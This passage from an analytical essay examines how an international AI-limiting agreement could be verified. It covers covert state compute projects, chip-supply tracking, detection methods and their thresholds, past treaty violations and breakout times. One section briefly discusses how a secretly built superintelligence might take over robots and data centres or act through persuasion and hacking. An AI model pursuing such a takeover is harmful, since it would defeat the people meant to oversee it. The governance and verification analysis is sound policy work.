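The project could still move at more than 0.5% of the normal pace, because research speeds up less than proportionally when more resources go into it at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains this by saying that progress is limited by the scarcer of two inputs: raw research effort, and the means of dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. A company with many chips can run many experiments at once, but it often needs the results of one before it can design the next. A small project has less to coordinate, so it wastes less of its resources.

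A simple way to express these diminishing returns is

relative pace = *s*<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *s* is the project's share of the research computing power and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. If *α* is 1, pace is proportional to computing power. If *α* is 0.5, pace follows the square root, and the project moves at √0.005, or about 7% of the full pace. It would then need about 14 years for a year's work, and a project starting in 2030 would finish in 2044.

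That agrees with the date in the scenario, but the model behind the scenario is more detailed, and nobody has measured *α* well enough to rely on it. The table shows how many years a secret project would need to do one year of full-speed research under different assumptions.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of research compute | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.7 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
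| 200,000 | 0.2% | 500 | 77 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 41 | 14 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 67 | 19 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| 2.8 million | 2.8% | 36 | 12 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

The returns to computing power matter at least as much as the number of chips. All the projects in the table, from the smallest to the largest, would finish before 2040 if *α* is 0.3, and none would if *α* is 0.7.

The estimate also depends on what the project is compared with. Competing companies own the world's research chips and repeat much of one another's work, so the frontier advances more slowly than their combined computing power would suggest. The project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The square root of that is 18%, which would shorten the 14 years to five and a half.

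Alexander reports a longer time. In his account, China hides all of the 1.5% of chips that the search misses, and the AI Futures Project calculates that China would still need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. In 2029, 1.5% would be 3 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of the research total, and the square-root relation would give about six years. That simple relation leaves out the final training runs, which take longer on a small stock of chips however good the research has been.

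The authors put the chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%. They think the deal itself is much more likely to dissolve or seriously degrade by then, at around 50%. The 10% depends on how fast the project moves and how likely it is to stay hidden, so it could be too low if the returns to computing power or the methods of detection are worse than they assume. They acknowledge substantial uncertainty, say that members of their team had different intuitions, and think further work could improve the analysis considerably.

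The estimate also depends on when the deal begins. In the scenario, it starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding. One author calls this a good position but says an earlier start would be better. If the deal began after AI could do this, a secret project could have automated researchers from the first day, so its hidden chips would supply labour as well as computing power.

### What happens when algorithms leak

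A hidden stock of chips becomes more useful as training methods improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If that is right, and every software improvement leaked to a secret project, the project could advance at about half the recent rate without gaining another chip. In practice it would advance more slowly, because some methods help only at a scale it could not reach.

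Plan A would make many of these methods public. Under its principle of total research transparency, companies would publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing. This is meant to let outsiders check the work for danger and to keep any one company from gaining too much power. Plan A acknowledges that any secret project would learn of a new approach to AI as soon as it was discovered, and that nobody could take that knowledge back.

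They try to limit the damage by controlling where progress comes from. Lawful companies would get most of their gains from larger training runs, because chips do not spread the way ideas do. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements in method that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed around particular hardware. New model designs and better optimisation methods spread much more easily.

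Suppose lawful companies need 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train a top-expert model. A secret project with 500,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year, so it would need 159 years to repeat the training run, even if it knew the whole method. To finish in one year, it would have to wait until better methods had reduced the compute required 159-fold.

RAND reports that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the 159-fold reduction would take just under five years. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 50% a year, the rate Rahman assumes for a pause, the reduction would take about twelve and a half years. 10<sup>30</sup> is only an illustration, but the gap between the two timelines shows how much Plan A's safety depends on slowing research.

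A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* doubts that regulators could do this well, because national agencies would be understaffed, companies would publish too little detail for others to judge a new method, and political leaders would have other priorities. The critic does not expect regulation to slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. At half speed, the secret project in the example above would reach its 159-fold reduction after almost ten years, around the time development is meant to restart under Plan A.

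Another participant in the discussion reports that one of the plan's authors conceded on a podcast that publishing discoveries may attract researchers, because many want recognition for their work. Transparency therefore cannot be relied on to remove the incentive to make discoveries, and regulation has to produce most of the slowdown.

Keeping research secret would cause a different problem. One commenter proposes allowing only researchers with security clearances to learn advanced methods, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replies that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could use it in secret. This secrecy would do more to stop private evasion than covert programmes by the two states most able to run them.

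How fast lawful research advances may matter more than how secret it is. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States also slows China. A secret project would probably depend on the lawful frontier in the same way. But Chinese developers are used to working with few chips. Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that a shortage of computing power had led them to look for algorithmic and engineering solutions. A secret programme short of computing power would need people with that experience.

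### A breakthrough that needs few chips

The strongest doubts about the model concern a discovery that would make half a million chips more than enough. One critic compares the hidden chips with human brains. By a common estimate, a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, so 500,000 H100s would have about the raw processing power of 500,000 brains. If researchers learned to use chips as efficiently as the brain uses neurons, the project's small share of the world's computing power would no longer limit it.

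A Plan A author replies that there have rarely been large, sudden design improvements that also work with far less computing power than frontier systems use. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The author would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort on such discoveries under Plan A.

The historical rarity of breakthroughs is better evidence about the early years of the deal than about the later ones, because the scenario has millions, and later billions, of AI models working at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s. The lawful ones would work under supervision, mainly on other problems, but their safety work could still reveal a better way to train AI. Another critic doubts that the world could contain so many capable researchers for years without one of them finding a route to superintelligence.

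Building a superintelligence in secret would not automatically give a state control of the world. One commenter argues that the superintelligence might still need factories, robots and weapons, and that other states would notice if it began to build them. It would have an easier time under Plan A than in a world with little AI, because it could try to take over existing robots and data centres. The commenter's argument holds only if a superintelligence could not achieve its aims through persuasion, hacking or a weapon that a small laboratory could make.

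### A small project during a long pause

The same chips would be much more useful to a secret project under the MIRI draft, because it would have no lawful competitors. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 83 minutes, and Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about four days.

One Plan A author worries about a secret project in a world that has shut down AI development and dismantled its chip industry. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage while lawful companies kept advancing. But if the shutdown lasted from 2030 to 2040, the project might improve its methods 10- to 100-fold and be only a few years from fully automating AI research. That is a gain of about 26% to 58% a year, far slower than the historical rate but enough to matter when everyone else has stopped. The author is unsure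 whether Plan A or a shutdown would cope better with a secret project.

The AI Futures Project's critics disagree about whether a state would attempt a secret project. One argues that governments willing to destroy their own chip industries would be too afraid of AI to build it in secret, and puts the chance that espionage would expose such a project above 70%. Another replies that fear affects the limit governments agree to, but a state would still gain an advantage by secretly going a little further than a rival. The first critic answers that states sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

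The disagreement is about how leaders see the danger. A leader who believes that any superintelligence would probably kill everyone gains nothing by building one first, but a leader who thinks the danger begins somewhat above the agreed limit might see a small violation as safe and useful.

### Why a secret chip factory is unlikely today

If a fifth of 500,000 H100-equivalents wore out each year, a secret project would have to replace 100,000 annually. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip at the time, performs 60% as well as an H100. The project would therefore need about 167,000 of these chips each year. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Supplying the project would have secretly taken about five-sixths of that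 output, from an industry that China had built openly with strong state support.

Leading AI chips are hard to produce in secret because their supply chain is narrow. ASML's lithography machines print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three producers of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, is another bottleneck. TSMC dominates the type used in leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative with comparable scale or yield (the share of finished units that work).

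A government would therefore have to obtain EUV machines, memory and packaging from companies under inspection or reproduce them all at home. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a covert frontier fab to remain infeasible for some years. High demand also makes large secret orders difficult, because a hidden buyer would be taking supplies from companies that already wanted more. IFP reports that TSMC and the main memory suppliers had far more orders than they could fill in 2026, and that some customers were offering double the usual price.

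This protection is strongest for the most advanced chips. China can already produce useful, if weaker, AI chips, such as the Ascend, despite export controls that deny it EUV machines. A Chinese government planning a violation might therefore try to divert chips from a known factory, which would be much easier than building a secret one. Inspectors would have to account for every wafer that entered the factory, including those the operator reported as defective.

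### What could make one possible

China is trying to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. Chan described an effort to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain in response to US-led export controls. As of April 2026, Chinese developers still had less computing power than their American competitors, partly because domestic chips were weaker and harder to obtain.

A new Chinese plant making lithography machines or memory would still be a large industrial operation with many suppliers, so domestic production would not by itself make a secret factory possible. But inspectors could no longer check a factory's output against imports of memory or other components, and the government under suspicion would control all the records.

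Falling computing requirements are a separate threat, because a violator that needs fewer or less advanced chips can use a smaller and simpler factory. Under the MIRI draft, about 80 H100s, or some 130 Ascend 910Cs, could complete a forbidden run within a year. A factory cannot shrink in proportion, because making a hundred chips takes most of the same machines as making many thousands. But it could use older machines that more companies make and more countries own.

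Barnett also considers a new way of making AI chips that would not need huge factories. He thinks this is speculative and unlikely to happen soon, because chip production is among the most complex industrial processes and new methods have taken decades to mature. He expects governments to find it much easier to track new production than to find the chips already sold.

### Fab inspections and equipment controls

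Inspectors at chip factories can count chips before a government has a chance to hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because data centres are hard to find and distributed training lets many small ones work together. Under Plan A, the two countries would send auditors to each other's chip factories.

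Koopmanschap and Barten would extend the default ban on transfers outside the monitoring system from chips to chip-making equipment. They also consider a complete halt to production feasible as a last resort, because so few factories and suppliers are involved. Of the eight existing proposals they compare, six would track chip production, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on chip-making equipment.

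Barnett recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated, at a minimum by allowing chip-making equipment only into countries likely to accept later verification. Export controls make it harder for China to build advanced fabs now, but they also give it a reason to develop the domestic suppliers that would make later inspections less reliable. An agreement could reduce that incentive by offering China a secure supply of chips for declared data centres in return for access to its factories.

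Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking both chips and chip-making machines as computing requirements fall. They expect a secret chip factory to remain larger and easier to detect than the data centre it would supply. Inspectors could therefore still find hidden chip factories after they had lost the ability to find hidden data centres.

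## How hidden data centres are found

Once a registry tracks new chips, investigators only have to search for undeclared older ones, which may number up to about a million. They can look for the building that houses the chips, its electricity supply, the money and people behind it, or someone willing to talk about it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. A country can use some from outside, while others require the suspected state's permission or special hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues value both outside observation and cooperation, but expect outside observation to reveal a state's activities only in broad outline, such as its investments in computing and power.

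### Satellite and aerial images

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Analysts who search satellite images for data centres therefore look mainly for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this equipment becomes harder to identify as sites get smaller.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is conspicuous.

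A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or hospital. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Satellite images | Aerial images | Electricity records |
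|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Work | Work partly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Work partly | Work partly |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The limit for satellites rests on very little evidence. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program to recognise data centres in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four is also a small sample, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

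Analysts would also have to deal with false alarms. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment allows larger data centres to escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that all three physical methods would fail against a concealed site of 10,000 H100-equivalents and be only partly effective against one of 100,000. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites in this range, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would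 draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

Better chips will make this problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips five years newer than the H100 would do about ten times as much work with the same power. A 10-megawatt site would then hold the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but its cooling equipment would look much the same as that of a 10-megawatt site using H100s.

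Thermal images can help show whether a building is in use. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, describes a satellite image showing heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards of a large bitcoin mine. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the company that made it says it reveals which parts of the site are operating. But bitcoin mines and AI data centres both give off a lot of heat, so analysts would need other evidence to tell them apart.

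Public researchers also rely on information that a secret project would not release. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combined satellite images of turbines with earlier posts by Elon Musk to conclude that one site had 110,000 Nvidia chips in operation. American states and towns differ in what they publish about construction, and sites below 100 megawatts attract less reporting.

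Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building. A state can also close its airspace to aircraft and drones. Satellites don't need a state's permission to pass overhead, so they are more useful against an uncooperative government.

### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. A data centre's consumption is high and nearly constant, so investigators can search an electricity company's records for customers with that pattern.

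Many other electricity customers use power much as data centres do, including bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills, cold stores and telephone exchanges. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of American businesses use a similar amount of power. Investigators with a list of electricity customers could check all the large ones, but not all the small ones.

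A government looking for a private violator can order electricity companies to hand over their records. Foreign inspectors looking for a state programme depend for these records on companies that the suspected government may own or control, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* nevertheless lists energy monitoring as a method that a country can use from outside. Foreign analysts can photograph power stations and substations, but they learn much less from this than they would from customer records.

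Electricity records are most useful alongside images, because a data centre that looks like a warehouse may use far more power than a real warehouse would.

### Money, purchases and jobs

Investigators can also check whether an organisation's spending matches its declared activities. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. Investigators can also look for a data centre through its suppliers' records, because it needs many specialised components besides chips. Changes in researchers' employment can point to a new project even when nobody knows where it is.

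These methods need the cooperation of banks, employers and suppliers. Police investigating a private violator can usually compel it. A state can falsify its own accounts and those of companies it controls, so foreign investigators would learn most from purchases abroad, where other governments can demand the seller's records. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods because a violator can forge documents, although anyone involved in a forgery might report it.

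The records also become less informative as sites shrink, since a smaller site needs fewer purchases and fewer staff.

### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can recruit people inside a secret project, break into its computers or intercept its communications. They do not need the suspected state's cooperation, and they can follow up leads from any of the other methods.

During training, chips exchange most of their data inside the data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that intercepting the remaining internet traffic gives at best a weak signal. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can reveal activity underground, where cameras are useless. But agents have to place these sensors near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

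Human sources may therefore become more important. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap, flood analysts with disinformation and possibly weaken the security of electronic communications. These changes would make a well-placed person more valuable. But it also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources.

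Governments may find it hard to accept another country's intelligence as proof, because agencies rarely want to reveal how they got it. Smaller countries would have to rely on the agencies of larger ones. Baker and colleagues think relying on intelligence could work in an agreement between the United States and China, since each would have its own reasons to watch the other. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national agencies.

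### Whistleblowers

A hidden data centre needs builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers and accountants as well as researchers, and any of them might know enough to report it.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 cases selected at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering it.

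The wrongdoing itself often went on much longer. In the 19 continuing cases with a known end date, it lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven. Detection after three years would come soon enough to interrupt the decade-long secret project that Plan A expects, but too late to stop a 740-day training run.

A secret state programme would probably stay hidden longer than these cases suggest. Beri and Baker studied only successful whistleblowers, and 73% of the cases were in the United States. Between 57% and 67% of all the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 13% received death threats.

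Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, legal protection, visas for foreign whistleblowers, and rewards of perhaps 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. Rewards based on fines suit cases where a company breaks the law, but a government running a secret programme might never pay a fine, so an international agreement would need a separate fund for rewards.

#### Protection from the whistleblower's own state

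A whistleblower in a state programme has to fear the police, and encrypted messages offer limited protection if their computer is compromised or their room contains a camera. Baker and colleagues instead propose regular private meetings in an office that foreign inspectors have secured.

The agreement would require the government to send relevant employees to visit the inspectors at intervals, whether or not they had anything to report. Every visit would last the same time, so a long conversation would not reveal who had reported something. During the visit, an employee could read the parts of the government's declaration that concerned their own work and tell the inspectors if something was wrong. Both sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand, to keep inspectors from using the meetings to steal trade secrets. Whistleblowers could also be offered asylum.

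The main difficulty with interviews is deciding whom to summon. The government would supply the list of employees and could leave out everyone who works at a hidden site. Inspectors could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and employees who did attend might report that colleagues were missing. But the chip manufacturer TSMC alone has around 100,000 employees, so inspectors could not interview everyone in the supply chain. Offering interviewees asylum would do little for relatives who stayed behind.

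A government could reduce the risk further by choosing a few loyal people and watching them closely. This has been difficult in AI because large models take many people to build. Published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Even if AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

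### Challenge inspections

When images and electricity records do not show whether a suspected building contains AI chips, a challenge inspection can settle the question, because inspectors can go inside and look. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections.

Inspection depends entirely on the other methods to identify a site. Baker and colleagues class it as supplementary for that reason, and because a violator could divide its chips among many small sites. The suspected state must also let inspectors in. An agreement can make refusal a violation in itself, but other governments still would not know what was in the building.

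Such inspections have been hard to use under weapons treaties. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it, but no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

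#### The risk to military secrets

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will learn more than they need to. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so some of the most sensitive buildings will contain the chips that inspectors want to count.

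The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host country to cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which areas inspectors may enter. Inspectors at a suspected data centre could work under similar limits, because they would mainly need to know whether it held AI chips and how many, and would not need to read the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that more than 80% of data centres' power goes to work other than AI, so tracking chips from the factory would spare many sensitive sites an inspection.

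These precautions work best for a military site with no AI chips. If a site has legitimate AI chips, inspectors will also want to know what the chips are doing, and answering exposes much more. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A state that agreed to this before inspections began would have less to protect and a weaker excuse for refusing entry.

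### What it means when every method finds nothing

No single method can rule out a hidden data centre, but several together can make one much less likely. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that the probability of a hidden site is 10% before anyone searches. Five methods each have a 50% chance of missing it, and none raises a false alarm. If the methods are independent, the chance that all five miss the site is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. More generally, if the starting probability is *p* and each of *n* methods misses with probability *m*, the probability that a site exists after every method finds nothing is

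*p* × *m*<sup>*n*</sup> / (*p* × *m*<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *p*).

With these numbers, it falls from 10% to about 0.35%. The table also shows the result if concealment raises each method's chance of missing a hidden data centre to 80%.

| Independent methods that find nothing | Each misses 50% of the time | Each misses 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.6% |
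| 5 | 0.35% | 3.5% |

The benefit depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If the five methods amount to only two independent ones, the remaining probability is 2.7%, nearly eight times as high. This could easily happen, because several of the methods share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and human spies all depend on somebody revealing the secret, so a small and loyal workforce weakens all three. Satellite images and electricity records both work less well when sites are small.

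Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe their six main approaches, which include those three personnel-based methods and technical monitoring of chips, as largely independent. They also argue that trying to evade one method can expose the violator to another. For example, hiding a site from satellites may require a specialist contractor, whose employees might talk. If so, the methods would work better together than the simple calculation suggests.

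A government could still have a form of concealment that defeats all five methods and any others like them. If there is a 20% chance that it does, and each method otherwise misses half the time, the probability that a hidden data centre exists after all five find nothing is about 2.4%. Any number of further methods of the same kind could not reduce it below about 2.2%, so investigators would gain more from one method that worked in a different way.

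A larger project gives investigators more chances to find it. If 500,000 chips were spread over fifty sites, and investigators had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, the chance that they would find none would be only about 8%. If the chance per site were 1%, it would be about 61%. Finding one site might also lead investigators to the others. A project with only a few hundred chips would not give investigators these advantages, but it could still be large enough for a run forbidden under the MIRI draft.

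### How past secret programmes came to light

#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and had no inspection system. It then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

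This case counts heavily against the idea that a large workforce cannot keep a secret. It also shows that suspicion may not be enough. Western governments had evidence of a violation for ten years before they understood its scale, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

#### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear material. From about 1982, it secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at the Tuwaitha complex, in buildings that visiting inspectors had no right to enter.

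The programme had run for about nine years when it was discovered in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, a defector described the enrichment work, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment. The IAEA had correctly accounted for nearly all the material Iraq declared, but had no effective way to search for what Iraq left out. This gap led to the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules that states can choose to accept.

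#### Natanz and Fordow

An exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after construction began. Western intelligence agencies were reportedly already watching it. The plant was not yet operating, but the IAEA later found that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years.

Iran built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies had followed the project for several years when their leaders revealed it in September 2009. Iran had reported the plant to the IAEA a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that these agencies had discovered it. Iran began enriching uranium there more than two years later. This is the most encouraging of these cases, because intelligence agencies found a well-protected site before it could be used.

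#### What carries over to AI

Defectors, exiles and spies contributed more to these discoveries than routine inspections did. Satellite images helped investigators examine suspected sites, but did not usually show what was happening inside. Discovery took from about two years for the building at Natanz to 18 for Iran's wider enrichment work. These are only the cases that came to light, so they provide no evidence about programmes that nobody found.

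Investigators now have better satellite images and much more public information. An AI agreement could also include the right to inspect undeclared sites, which the IAEA lacked in practice in Iraq. But uranium work leaves particles that inspectors can identify on a swab, while AI chips leave no comparable trace once removed.

A data centre can also become dangerous much sooner after its discovery than a nuclear site. Fordow still needed more than two years of work when it was discovered, but 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI limit within three days of being switched on. Detection delays that were tolerable for nuclear weapons could therefore be far too long for a secret AI project that needed only a few chips.

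Governments can also wrongly conclude that a country has a hidden programme. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that the country still had chemical and biological weapons, partly on the word of a defector who had invented his story. Inspectors found no stockpiles. Investigators who lower their standard of proof to find an AI project sooner will also accuse more innocent governments.

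## Overt breakout: leaving the agreement and building openly

A state that breaks out openly expels the inspectors or declares that the agreement no longer binds it, and other governments know the same day. They do not need chip registries, satellite searches or whistleblower programmes to uncover the violation. They have to work out how long they have to respond and what they are willing to do.

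Intelligence gathering still matters before a state leaves the agreement, because a government that plans to leave has good reason to finish its preparations first. Other states may then see only the last part of the process and have less time to respond than the violator had to prepare.

### The steps of a breakout

Expelling inspectors takes a day or two. The government then takes control of the chips on its territory, most of which belong to companies. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. If those shares still held in Plan A's scenario, where the world has 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, the US government could seize about 150 million and the Chinese government about 30 million. No other country could seize nearly as many. Seizing the chips would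 hurt a country's own economy, because companies use many of them to serve customers.

If the chips have technical locks, such as licences that expire, a state leaving the agreement has to disable them. This slows down a state that hasn't prepared, but locks can help one that has. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares agreements that rely on locks with agreements that rely on inspection alone. Under inspection alone, if one side defects suddenly, the other can respond at once by doing the same. With locks, a state that has secretly learned to disable them can start immediately, while its rival's chips remain restricted until the rival finds its own method. Under Plan A, the violator could also withhold the codes that its rival's chips need to keep running.

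The state can now train a model above the limit, starting with the best permitted models and people who know how to train them. Under Plan A, it would also have published methods that regulators had barred companies from using. Forethought warns that a defector could apply all of these methods almost instantly.

Expanding chip production is the slowest step. No country makes every component of a leading AI chip, and the countries that supply the missing ones would presumably stop selling them to a state that broke out. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated Huawei's output without access to the best foreign equipment. Even on assumptions it calls very aggressive, Huawei would make four million AI chips in 2027, with a combined computing power only about 2% of that of Nvidia's output that year. A state that breaks out therefore has to rely mainly on the chips it already has.

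### Breakout time with the chips in place

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from what the agreement permits to a dangerous capability. It covers seizing and unlocking chips, building new ones if necessary, finding better methods, and training and testing the model. Some of these steps can overlap.

Suppose a state seizes 80 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, so a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the highest limit in the published proposals, would take

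10<sup>27</sup> / (80,000,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 31,250 seconds,

or about nine hours. No real training run could go that fast.

The chips would be spread across many data centres, and the links between data centres are much slower than the links inside them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will have two million chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100, that site alone would need about two weeks. Newer chips would be faster, but training updates the model many times, and each update depends on the one before. If a run needed 500,000 updates and each took at least two seconds, it would last more than eleven days however many chips were used.

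Hardware failures would add delays. At the rate Meta experienced while training Llama 3.1-405B, a cluster of 80 million chips would have a failure every two or three seconds.

Most of the time would probably go into research. A state that has never built a dangerous model does not know which design, data or training method will produce one, and it may need many experiments and several failed runs to find out. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median forecast in July 2026 was for AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. On that forecast, a state that broke out with mid-2026 models would need roughly two and a half years to reach full automation if it could match the pace of the whole unrestrained industry, and longer if it had only its own chips and researchers.

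A breakout late in Plan A would start much closer to superintelligence, and with far more chips, than an early one. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, goes about five times faster with ten times as much computing power. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

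These figures come from extrapolating a rough relationship a long way, and the limits on training speed described above make the last one hard to believe. They still show that breakout time under Plan A would shrink every year unless the agreement also kept a violator from getting the new chips.

### What fewer chips would change

The arithmetic for a single run shows how deep the cuts would have to be.

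| H100-equivalents available | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 80 million | 9 hours |
| 8 million | 3.6 days |
| 800,000 | 5 weeks |
| 80,000 | 1 year |
| 8,000 | 10 years |

If a large training run takes at least a couple of weeks anyway, cutting a state's stock of chips from 80 million to 8 million would barely delay it. But the cut would slow research, because the state could run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers at once. Forethought cites an estimate that research would take about five times as long with a tenth of the chips and 25 times as long with a hundredth.

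A state whose chips have all been destroyed must first make new ones, so its breakout time depends on which factories survive. A factory with Huawei's estimated capacity in 2025, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s a year, would need eight months to make 80,000 H100-equivalents, if it could still get memory and other parts. Those chips could complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year. Destroying the chips but leaving such a factory would therefore add less than a year to the breakout time.

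If the state has also lost its factories and its suppliers' machines, rebuilding might take a decade or more, as Scher and colleagues suggest. The state would have to reproduce equipment that took several countries decades to develop, and other states could watch its sites and interrupt the work. Better algorithms would shorten this time by reducing the number of chips the state needed.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

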